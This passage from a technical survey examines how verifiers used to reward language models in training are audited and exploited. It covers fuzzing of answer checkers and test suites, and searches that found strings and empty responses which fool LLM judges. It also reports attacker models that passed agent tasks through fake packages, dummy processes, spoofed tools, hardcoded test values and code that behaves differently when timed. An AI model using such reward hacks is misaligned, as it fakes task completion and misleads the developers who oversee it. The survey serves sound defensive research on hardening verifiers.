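Whether these ten are errors depends on the specification. Ray's strict verifier requires a marked final answer. Hugging Face built Math-Verify partly because other checkers expected exact patterns such as "Final answer is X", which it says could lower a model's measured score by as much as 40 points. Math-Verify therefore looks for the answer in whatever format the response uses. Accepting an unmarked answer may be right if the aim of training is a correct number, but it is a false positive if the prompt requires a marked one. In that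 case, a policy might learn to list several candidate numbers without marking any as final. Hugging Face recommends stricter settings when Math-Verify's output is used as a reward, including turning off the repair of malformed notation.

A checker based on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, accepted all 40 right responses and none of the 60 wrong ones. But it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for Math-Verify. Since it accepted every right response, all 24 must have been wrong, so 24 of its 60 correct rejections came from parsing failures. In the replay of tool calls, the validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong calls because it parsed none of them. The replay therefore didn't test whether a well-formed call with wrong values would pass.

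Developers sometimes ship a loose and a strict version of the same check. XTuner, a library for training language models, has two ways to extract an answer to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The strict method extracts only a number that follows four hash marks, while the flexible one takes the last number it finds. A differential test would flag every response that ends with the right number but lacks the hash marks, although many developers would happily reward it. The strict method can also accept answers that the flexible one rejects. It removes the comma from "1,000" before comparing it with a stored answer of 1000, and the flexible method does not, so "1,000" after the hash marks passes only the strict check. Both methods also treat a full stop directly after the number as part of it, so they reject a correct answer at the end of a sentence.

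*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) uses metamorphic testing, which doesn't need a strict verifier as the oracle. It alters answers in ways whose effect on correctness follows from the change itself. For example, adding a full stop to a correct answer leaves it correct, so a verifier that rejects the result has made an error, as has one that accepts the answer after its number is increased by 1. Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. To keep disagreements about format out of the error counts, Xin scored each verifier only on the forms of answer within its claimed scope, though deciding what that scope includes requires judgement.

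This search found mostly false negatives. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten correct answers. Two configurations of Math-Verify gave different results on 49.9% of these answers. In the configuration that reads LaTeX, the notation models usually use for mathematics, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

Xin also found a false positive that nobody had planted. One checker was a reference design that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted all 206 off-by-one answers to problems whose correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected all 1,081 where the correct answer was smaller. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. A policy could easily run into this error, since being off by one is an ordinary mistake. An audit with only small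 numbers would have missed it, and so would a comparison of two verifiers with the same tolerance.

Rule-based checkers seem to produce few false positives on responses that models actually write. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three checkers, including Math-Verify, on responses from a strong reasoning model. They compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's labels, which agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 examples. At least 99% of the math answers the checkers accepted were correct, which is the source of the figure cited earlier. On the hardest dataset, though, the share of correct answers they accepted fell to 78%.

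That 99% is a share of accepted responses, while Ray's rates are shares of wrong responses, so they are not directly comparable. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct and a checker accepts 688 of those 800. If 99% of what it accepts is correct, it also accepts about seven of the 200 wrong responses, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Ray's loose math verifier has a much higher rate, 83.2%, which is expected because Ray's fuzzer targets known bugs and a model answering a problem does not. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Math-Verify as the reward, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, which suggests that the policy found no large exploit.

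### Fuzzing the test inputs

Varying the test inputs makes it much easier to get an oracle, because a programming task often comes with a reference solution that gives the expected output for any valid input. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used reference solutions to build EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing programming benchmarks. EvalPlus produced the 80-fold expansion of HumanEval mentioned earlier.

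EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing inputs to generate about 30 difficult new inputs per task, which serve as seeds. A fuzzer then mutates the seeds according to their data types. It adds or subtracts one from a number, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or replaces items in a list. The replacement may also be a mutated item. A list of numbers therefore stays a list of numbers, whereas AFL's random bit flips would mostly produce text that Python couldn't read. Some mutants still break the rules of the task, such as a negative number where the input should be positive. To filter these out, EvalPlus adds explicit input conditions to 83 of the 164 tasks. The fuzzer adds valid mutants to the pool and continues, up to about 1,000 inputs per task. EvalPlus runs the submitted program and the reference solution on each input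 and compares their outputs.

One HumanEval task asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that finds the common elements, sorts them, and then converts the result to a set to remove duplicates. A Python set doesn't preserve order, so the last step can undo the sorting. Liu and colleagues show three of the benchmark's own inputs, all of which the program passes:

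- [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] should give [].
- [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] should give [2, 3].
- [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] should give [2, 3, 4].

The program passes by luck. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots and puts the whole number *n* in slot *n* mod 8 if that slot is free. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first.

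Suppose the fuzzer has the lists [6, 8, 1] and [6, 7, 1] in its pool. Their common elements are 1 and 6, and the program correctly returns [1, 6]. Adding one to the 7 makes both lists [6, 8, 1], an input that EvalPlus did generate. The reference solution returns [1, 6, 8], and the wrong program returns [8, 1, 6]. The fuzzer can find this error without any information about Python's sets, by trying enough lists and comparing the outputs. With the original three tests as a verifier, the program would have received the full reward every time.

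The expansion raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Unlike Ray's bugs, these gaps were in a benchmark that researchers already relied on, and the wrong programs came from language models. But those programs were failed attempts to solve the tasks, so the results show how often a weak test suite accepts unintentional errors, not how often a policy would learn to exploit it.

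Liu and colleagues also reimplemented the reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the tasks. In one, a date-checking function rejected 31 December 1999 because it combined "and" with "or" incorrectly, and none of the benchmark's own tests revealed the error. A differential test against that reference would have marked correct programs as wrong, so adding inputs without checking the reference can replace false positives with false negatives.

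The same problem affects MBPP+, the EvalPlus version of the MBPP collection of short Python problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per task and that EvalPlus generated another 105.4. Before training, 15.3% of the sampled programs that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. The study later examined all 2,821 such programs that earned a reward while one of the models trained on the original tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as generated tests that rejected correct code, inputs that the task didn't allow, and time limits. Counting disagreements can therefore overstate a suite's false positives by about a factor of two, even with a reference solution.

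### Tests aimed at one program

EvalPlus generates one set of inputs for a task and runs every submission on it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach black-box fuzzing and criticises it for missing any error that the inputs don't happen to trigger. CodeHacker instead gives a language model one submission and asks it to break that program, as contestants on the programming site Codeforces do when they "hack" each other's solutions.

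The model tests the tools that will judge its attacks before it attacks any submission. One tool, the validator, checks whether an input is legal, so the model tries to get illegal inputs past it and to find legal ones that it rejects. Another, the checker, judges outputs on problems with more than one right answer. The model submits wrong outputs that look right, which amounts to fuzzing the responses, and right outputs that are unusual. It then repairs any tool that fails. People had to intervene on fewer than 5% of problems, mostly very hard ones.

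The model can then run the submission on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and write a program that generates a large input. EvalPlus's seeds are limited in size because a language model can't type out a graph with 100,000 nodes, but it can write a short program that builds one. A hack counts only if the input is legal, the reference solution handles it correctly and the submission fails. The language model never supplies the expected output, so its arithmetic mistakes can't create a false success.

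Shi and colleagues tested CodeHacker on submissions that the official tests had rejected but an existing benchmark accepted. Using DeepSeek V3.2, it broke 64.8% of them, but only 23.8% with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. After they added CodeHacker's tests to the benchmark, the share of wrong submissions it accepted fell from about 14% to 4% on ordinary problems, and from 16% to 4% on problems with several right answers. The share of correct submissions it accepted fell by about 0.2 percentage points. The improvement would probably be smaller on new programs, because many of the added tests targeted wrong submissions from the same benchmark.

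These results don't show how much of the gain comes from reading the program. Shi and colleagues did not report how many of the same submissions a conventional fuzzer would break with the same budget. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the component that analyses the submission lowered the success rate only from 51.4% to 49.9%, while removing the loop that revises failed attempts lowered it to 46.6%.

Some submissions compare long strings by comparing short numerical summaries, called hashes, and fail when two different strings have the same hash. Blind mutation is very unlikely to produce such a pair, so another component of CodeHacker computes one. It broke every submission of this type that it attacked, about 0.4% of the total. This flaw is serious in a contest, where an opponent chooses the inputs, but it may matter less in training, because the program gives the right answer on almost any input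 that anyone would use.

Test inputs, however well chosen, can expose a wrong program only if the verifier runs the program on them and compares the results correctly. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the program that replaced its own test function would pass 764 tests as easily as three. To find that exploit before training, a developer has to search over possible responses rather than test inputs.

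## What does automated search find when the verifier is a language model?

A developer can fuzz a language-model judge, like an answer matcher, only by varying the responses. A response that contains no answer is wrong whatever the question, so if the judge accepts one, the developer can recognise the false positive without a further oracle. This is an advantage over the searches described so far.

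### How a judge produces a reward

Judges can return scores, rankings or choices between candidates, as Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges discussed here only decide whether a response matches a reference answer. The training program puts the question, the policy's response and the reference answer into a fixed prompt. The judge replies YES or NO, and the program turns the reply into a reward of 1 or 0.

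A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, therefore reduce the verdict to a single number at the start of the reply:

*F* = (logit of "No") − (logit of "Yes").

The judge rejects the response if *F* is positive and approves it if *F* is negative.

The program around the judge may be a few lines long and free of bugs, because the errors are in the model parameters that produce *F*. Reading an answer matcher's source code can reveal the tolerance that lets off-by-one answers through, but reading the judge's code won't reveal that it approves empty responses. Code coverage can't guide the search either, because every response runs the same code, and counting active neurons instead has its own problems. *F* is more useful because it shows how close a rejected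 response came to approval, so a search with access to the logits can rank its failed attempts.

### Ten responses without an answer

Researchers discovered one of the best-known flaws in language-model judges because a policy had already exploited it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as judge. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted of the same two-word introduction to some reasoning, with no reasoning after it. The judge approved about 90% of the policy's responses.

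Zhao and colleagues then picked ten responses by hand: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. They submitted each as the answer to every question in five datasets.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
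| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human annotators on normal responses almost as well as GPT-4o did. Newer judges resist most of these patterns, but not always all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two Qwen models released in 2026 on 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response. One model accepted a single bare symbol on 84.7% of problems and every other kind on at most 3.2%. The other accepted no kind on more than 1.5%. According to Gupta and Joshi, discriminative verifiers, which classify a response instead of writing out a verdict, also resist simple patterns that fool generative verifiers up to 77.9% of the time.

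Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and good accuracy, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own answer rather than with the policy's. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a general reasoning dataset, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer.

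Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Polling different judges may also help less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

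Zhao and colleagues also tried a simple automated search that started from three of the known phrases, as a fuzzer starts from seeds, and looked through 1.5 million short texts for those closest in meaning. This kind of search finds variants of exploits that someone already knows. Six of the texts it found fooled GPT-4o on an average of 26.3% of the questions in GSM8K, the school math dataset.

### A search without seeds

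AdvJudge-Zero starts with no known exploits. It uses the judge to generate candidate responses, in these steps:

1. It takes a question and reference answer from a sample of 50, and gives the model only the question and a cue that a solution should follow.
2. It keeps the 300 tokens that the model considers most likely to come first.
3. It extends each by one token and keeps the 200 most likely two-token strings. It repeats this up to a length of seven tokens, keeping fewer strings each time. This procedure is a beam search.
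4. It inserts each string into the full judging prompt as the response and keeps those that make *F* negative.
5. After all 50 questions, it ranks the strings by how many questions they worked on.

On one data-centre GPU, this takes 30 to 40 minutes for each pairing of a judge with a dataset.

Some strings that are assumed to contain no answer do contain one. When Li and colleagues ran the search directly on Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, 491 of the 526 apparent finds contained the reference answer to at least one of the questions, and the judge was right to approve them on those questions. The remaining 35 each worked on a single question. Without a check for reference answers, the search would have reported mostly correct grading as a large flaw in the judge.

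### Perplexity as a test of reachability

Li and colleagues cite perplexity as evidence that a policy could plausibly write their strings. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives a string of *n* tokens the probability *p*, the perplexity is *p*^(−1/*n*). A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens' probabilities have a geometric mean of one in ten.

The beam search produced strings with perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with 10⁶ to 10⁸ for a gradient-based attack. Such an attack uses the judge's parameters to calculate which token substitutions would most increase the chance of a "Yes", and this calculation does not favour text that anyone would write.

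The gradient-based strings were three tokens long, so even at a perplexity of 10⁶ the probability of writing one is 10⁻¹⁸. The 204,800-response training run in the earlier example would have about one chance in five trillion of containing it. A three-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in a thousand and would appear about 205 times in that run. At a perplexity of 100, it would have a 19% chance of appearing at least once. A seven-token string with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, so low perplexity alone does not make a long string reachable.

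The comparison also favours the beam search because, for each question, Li and colleagues reported only the lowest perplexity in each set of strings, and the string with that perplexity may not fool the judge on that question. Using the minimum strengthens the case that a policy would not find the gradient-based strings, since even the most natural of them was too improbable to sample, but it doesn't show how probable a typical beam-search string is. The probabilities also came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the policy in training may be a different model.

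Perplexity also doesn't measure what follows the string. Many good solutions begin with a stock phrase, but the exploit requires the policy to stop there. Lyu and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely did this. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, fell into any of the 14 patterns. Perplexity is good at ruling out strings that no policy would write, but it can't show that a policy would give a string as its complete response.

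### Whole responses and appended strings

Li and colleagues first used each string as the whole response, testing six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs, at least one string in the pool fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. The ten hand-picked responses had average success rates between 54% and 72% on three of the datasets and 96.5% on GSM8K.

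These figures count a question as lost if any string works, and the new pools were much larger than ten. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, all 936 strings together reached 99.85%. The best single string reached 32.7%, and the ten highest-ranked reached 61.5%, less than the 68.0% for the ten hand-picked responses. For this model and dataset, at least, the search gained more from the number and variety of its strings than from how well each one worked alone.

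The distinction matters for training because the number of tasks that share an exploit affects whether a policy learns it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this effect by holding the false-positive rate fixed and varying the number of prompts for which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer. It reports that this sharing can suppress reward hacking as well as amplify it.

A policy usually attempts the problem, so Li and colleagues also appended the strings to short wrong answers. At least one string got the wrong answer accepted on 58.1% of questions with Omni-Judge, 27.5% with Llama-3.2-3B, 23.0% with Qwen3-30B, and no more than 8% with the other Qwen and Gemma judges. Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers.

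The judges also failed for different reasons. Many strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated either words from the judging prompt or the markers that separate turns in a chat. When the researchers removed all such strings from a test pool, Omni-Judge's rate for whole responses fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, and one everyday word fooled it on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. Developers can't strip ordinary words from responses before judging them, as they can with chat markers.

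### Repairing the judge

Li and colleagues then used the strings to harden three judges, fine-tuning each on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers to approve, and half were responses to reject. The responses to reject included bare strings, realistic wrong answers and strings embedded in plausible sentences. The training strings came from one family of models and the test strings from others.

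Drawing the training strings at random was enough for Qwen3-30B, whose false-positive rate on the test strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. For Omni-Judge, the same method eliminated errors on the training strings but left the test rate at 32.3%, slightly above the original 30.4%. Most of the remaining failures were on one dataset, and nearly all of those came from strings that imitate the heading above the reference answer. Such strings were almost absent from the training pool.

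The researchers next sorted the same 265 training strings into nine classes by form and drew from each class equally often. Omni-Judge's test rate fell to 10.0%. The difference was even larger with only ten training strings. The rate was 98.2% after training on the ten that had worked on the most questions, and 4.0% after training on ten spread across the classes.

The variety of mechanisms thus mattered more than the number of strings, but the evidence comes from one judge. On the two Qwen-based judges, both recipes left test rates below 1%. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, and some are erratic. Fifty strings gave a rate of 99.9%, far worse than no repair. Li and colleagues attribute this to 41 of the strings coming from two classes. Two automatic methods of grouping the strings did about as badly, so the benefit depended on classes that the researchers had defined after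 reading about 100 strings from the pool, and a new kind of exploit might not fit any of those classes.

Repeating the search with a different random seed produced 3,954 new strings. At least one of them fooled the class-balanced Omni-Judge on 12.3% of questions and the repaired Qwen3-30B on 10.3%. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 0.4%, perhaps partly because the larger pool gives the judge more chances to fail on each question.

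### What the policy found

To test the repair in training, Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO for 500 steps of 16 responses each. A run counts as collapsed if at least 200 of its 8,000 responses are false positives, which is a low bar. With the original Qwen3-30B as judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 236 and 275 false positives, and the third had 5,629. With the hardened judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed, and the average number of false positives per MATH run fell from 655 to 42. The hardened judge in these runs came from the random recipe, so they don't test the value of breadth.

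AdvJudge-Zero could not have found the policy's main exploit, the empty response, because it tries only strings of one to seven tokens. Completely empty responses made up 88% of the 13,190 false positives with the original judge, while outputs resembling the chat markers in the pool of strings the search found made up about 2%. Training the judge on that pool still cut the number of approved empty responses from 11,594 to 74.

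Static results were also a poor guide to which judges a policy would exploit. Strings from the search fooled Omni-Judge on 99.4% of MATH questions, but the small policy never wrote such strings, and training against the unrepaired judge did not collapse. The same test fooled General-Verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning first, on 0.0% of questions, but all five training runs against it collapsed. When a response was cut off, General-Verifier sometimes supplied an answer itself and then approved it. Its low rate may depend on how the researchers ran it, since Zhao and colleagues had found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions.

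Lyu and colleagues better forecast which pattern a policy would exploit first by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate for each pattern by the share of the policy's responses that contained it. Their policy produced the patterns too rarely to exploit them unaided, so the researchers planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3% to 4%. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation followed, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of them. Searching the judge can provide the false-positive rates, but only for patterns the search tries, and the frequency of each pattern has to be measured in the policy's responses.

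## What do language-model attackers find that mutation misses?

In an agent task, a policy runs commands in a computer environment, reading the output of each before running the next, and the verifier inspects what the policy leaves behind. An exploit can therefore be a sequence of actions on files, processes or timers, with no malformed answer for a fuzzer to find. Developers look for such exploits with an attacker, a language model told to earn the reward without doing the task.

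### Exploits made of actions

One task in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, asks for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways attackers passed without setting one up: installing empty packages named after the required ones, starting a dummy process under the display server's name, and replacing the tool that reports screen sizes with a program that prints the expected text.

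A fuzzer could mutate sequences of commands, but most mutants would fail to run or would change nothing that the verifier checks. The verifier usually scores only the final state, so an exploit that is one command short gets the same 0 as a command with a typo. The fuzzer therefore can't save partial progress, unlike in the earlier example of an input that has to pass three checks. A language model can already write a program that prints what the display tool normally prints.

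Attackers can also exploit timers. In the KernelBench benchmark, a model writes programs for graphics processors, and the reward depends on how much faster they run than a reference program. In one of Zeng and colleagues' cases, the attacker's program computed correct results when the verifier checked them but returned zeros when the verifier timed it. A fuzzer that varies a single output would not produce this exploit, because it depends on the program behaving differently from one call to the next.

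These audits did not run a mutation fuzzer on the same terminal tasks, and nobody has measured the gap between the two searches there. The claim that mutation would miss such exploits is therefore inferred from how the two searches work.

### Running and judging an attacker

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest published set of such attacks. The researchers audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work. They kept each task's normal instructions and added a passage telling the model to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They worked blind, without the verifier's source code.

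In the first stage, more than 40,000 attempts produced at least one apparent hack on each of 395 tasks. The researchers attacked those tasks again in a second stage and confirmed 331 as hackable. This stage produced 6,289 trajectories, the complete records of what an attacker did. A language-model judge labeled 3,632 of them as hacks and 1,216 as legitimate solutions, and the other 1,441 earned no reward.

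The judge was necessary because attackers often solve the task legitimately. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the reward 2,146 times, 1,027 of them with legitimate solutions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the task legitimately only 38 times. Counting every pass as a hack would have nearly doubled the hack count for Opus and barely changed it for Gemini.

In 2,243 of the hacks, the attacker's work passed every test but contained no real logic. In 1,071 the attacker made up the expected output, and in 428 it replaced system programs or standard libraries. (A trajectory can belong to more than one category.) Many of these hacks exploit a familiar error, a test suite that checks too little.

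The researchers checked the judge by hand on the first 49 tasks that contained a hack and found no mistakes, though the error rate could still be as high as about 6% of tasks. But attackers told to cheat tend to discuss it openly, which makes them easy to judge. Bercovich and colleagues tested this with a monitor that scored each trajectory for suspicious behavior. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest trajectories, the monitor caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning and 44% when it saw only actions and their results. Bercovich (2026) writes in *Good Benchmarks* that a person still has to read the trajectory to see what went wrong.

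*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids using a judge by planting two kinds of exploit in each environment and recording whether an agent uses them. This detects only the planted exploits reliably, so the method can measure an agent's willingness to cheat but can't find errors that nobody knew about.

### One set of attacks, three counts

The same group later built a hacker-fixer loop, in which one model attacks a verifier and another repairs it. During this work, the group published three different counts of hackable tasks, each with the same total of 3,632 hack trajectories. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites the middle count.

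| Count | Hackable tasks | Tasks audited | Share | From SETA | From the other benchmarks | From Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 331 | 1,860 | 17.8% | 241 | 90 | 14 |
| June 2026 | 323 | 1,968 | 16.4% | 238 | 85 | 13 |
| October 2026 | 409 | 1,860 | 22.0% | 238 | 171 | 47 |

Both denominators cover the same tasks, but the total of 1,968 includes 108 of them twice because some benchmarks overlap, with 88 shared tasks in one pair and 20 in another. With the smaller denominator, the June share would be 17.4%.

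The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to explain, and Zeng and colleagues don't give a reason. All of it comes from tasks outside SETA, where the number of hackable tasks doubled. New attacks can't be the reason if the trajectories are the same. The number of passing trajectories and the share that the judge labeled as hacks also didn't change. The October count can't just be the April count plus the tasks that failed confirmation, since only 395 tasks reached that stage. The remaining possibilities are a different rule for assigning trajectories to tasks, or a change in the underlying data that left the total the same.

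The discrepancy is tolerable for the audit as a whole, because between a sixth and just over a fifth of the tasks were hackable by any count. It matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to train on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 15% of the tasks are at risk by one count and 53% by another.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains that the released hack trajectories include both serious exploits and "non-serious" hacks that earned the reward, so a stricter definition could give fewer hackable tasks. Counting trajectories or hackable tasks is also different from counting errors. The April count has about 11 hack trajectories per hackable task, many of them presumably repeats. Bercovich points out that one error in the harness, the shared software that runs every task, can make hundreds of tasks hackable.

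The exploits in *Terminal Wrench* may be less specific to each task than the paper describes. When Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier into a separate container, out of the attacker's reach, that single change cut one attacker's success rate from 70% to 30%, which suggests that many of the tasks shared a weakness.

### What source access adds

An attacker that can read the verifier's source code doesn't have to guess what the verifier checks. In tests of an early version of the hacker-fixer loop, attackers with source access found an exploit in one KernelBench task twice, while blind attackers, which couldn't read the source, missed it in all 49 attempts. This result alone is weak evidence about whether a policy would find the exploit. If blind attackers find an exploit once in a thousand attempts, they will miss it in 49 attempts 95% of the time, but a policy with the same success rate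 would probably find it within a few thousand responses.

Zeng and colleagues provide a larger comparison on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. Access to the source code raised the share of successful attempts from 43.5% to 82.4% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 69.9% to 99.3% for Claude Opus 5 and from 23.2% to 83.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best attacker succeeded three times as often as the worst without the source code, but only 1.2 times as often with it, so much of the difference between blind attackers seems to come from how well they guess what the tests check. The researchers chose tasks that a weaker model could already hack, so these figures don't measure how common hackable tasks are.

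The same data show why an attack success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. Sol succeeded in 43.5% of blind attempts but hacked 68.6% of tasks at least once in three tries. If every task had been equally easy to hack, three tries would have succeeded on 82% of them. The shortfall means that Sol hacked some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, and more attempts would help mostly with the tasks in between.

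A policy in training usually can't read the verifier's source code, so at first it will behave more like a blind attacker than one with source access. But it also gets a reward after each of many thousands of responses, and can learn indirectly what the tests accept. Blind attacks can therefore miss exploits that the policy could find later, while attacks with source access turn up some that a policy may never find. On 62 tasks from the recent Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan's attacker hacked only two, both after reading the verifier. A developer would want to fix those two, but they are weak evidence that training on the benchmark would teach a policy to exploit it.

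### Checking exploits against the correct fix

Most of these results depend on a language model to judge whether a passing attempt was legitimate. Rajan replaced much of that judgement with a differential test. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes a reported problem in a real Python project and the project's tests check the patch. Each task includes a gold patch, which is the project developers' own fix.

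The attacker received the report, the tests that had to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labeled as the fix to avoid. It then proposed up to three wrong patches, and Rajan ran those with high enough attacker confidence. If a patch passed the tests, Rajan compared its text with the gold patch. Another model also wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both patched versions. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

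| Attacker | Hackable tasks, of 49 | Share | Share where the difference appears on an input described in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 28, 29 and 28 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold excerpt, average of three runs | 14, 18 and 15 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the hacks are blatant. One patch set its security variables only for the file names in the test, and another returned the exact value the test checked for.

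Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the gold patch or trivial edits of it. The comparison with the gold patch excluded those three tasks from the hackable share, which would otherwise have been 28.6%. When Rajan withheld the gold excerpt from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 4% when it could see what to avoid. The attacker sometimes labeled such a patch as the true fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one, though the model may also have memorized some of these public repairs.

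The last column of the table uses a stricter measure because a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a valid repair. The report may not specify what should happen on an unusual input, and two good programmers could handle it differently. But a dozen inputs can also miss a real difference. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found one that looked like a hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%).

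The hackable share of the same 49 tasks can be 8% or 58%, and it reaches 71% if a task counts as hackable when any of Sonnet 5.5's three runs hacked it. A hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, so a developer who reports that 22% of an environment is hackable also has to report which model attacked it, what it could see, how many attempts it had and what counted as wrong. The sample is also small, with 49 tasks from two projects. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.4% figure is roughly 13% to 36%, and it doesn't account for how other projects may differ.

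The rate without the gold excerpt is more relevant to training, since a policy doesn't see the correct answer. But even without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 was trying to cheat, while most policies start out trying to solve the task.

### Language models and fuzzers in software security

One comparison comes from software security, where Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Fuzzers had already searched the code heavily, and automated testing tools had executed the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. The flaw appears only when a single video frame consists of exactly 65,536 separately coded slices, which random mutation is very unlikely to produce. A model that reads the code can detect that this number collides with a value the program reserves for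 another purpose, and then construct the frame.

The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. VentureBeat describes it as a logic error that depends on how several network options interact. Both cases resemble the exploits in agent tasks, where the hard part is arranging several conditions at once.

However, the comparison is biased toward the language model. Developers had already fixed the flaws that fuzzers found in FFmpeg over the years, so most of the remaining ones were hard for fuzzers to find. A newly written verifier has not been through this process, so a fuzzer might find many flaws in it.

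The evidence about the model's own errors is also incomplete. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that the public doesn't know how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model misjudged the severity of 14 findings in a set of 27, nearly always by overstating it. A crash can confirm a security flaw without anyone trusting the model's account, but a claimed reward exploit needs a separate oracle.

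Teams that build automated systems for finding flaws have mostly combined language models with fuzzing. From 2014 to 2016, the US defense research agency DARPA held a contest in which systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing to attack simplified programs. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, moved to real open-source software and encouraged the use of language models, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025). *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organizers still built the challenge on OSS-Fuzz, Google's framework for continuous fuzzing.

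*SoK* (2026) compares the seven finalists and shows that all of them ran fuzzers in parallel and six used language models to write seeds for them. Some asked a model for help when the fuzzer could not get past a condition in the code. Five passed candidate inputs between the model and the fuzzer, so that the fuzzer could use a model's near miss as a seed or the model could build on an input the fuzzer had found. The same approach could work on a verifier, with a language-model attacker proposing a way around the tests and a fuzzer trying thousands of variations on it.

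### Where mutation is still better

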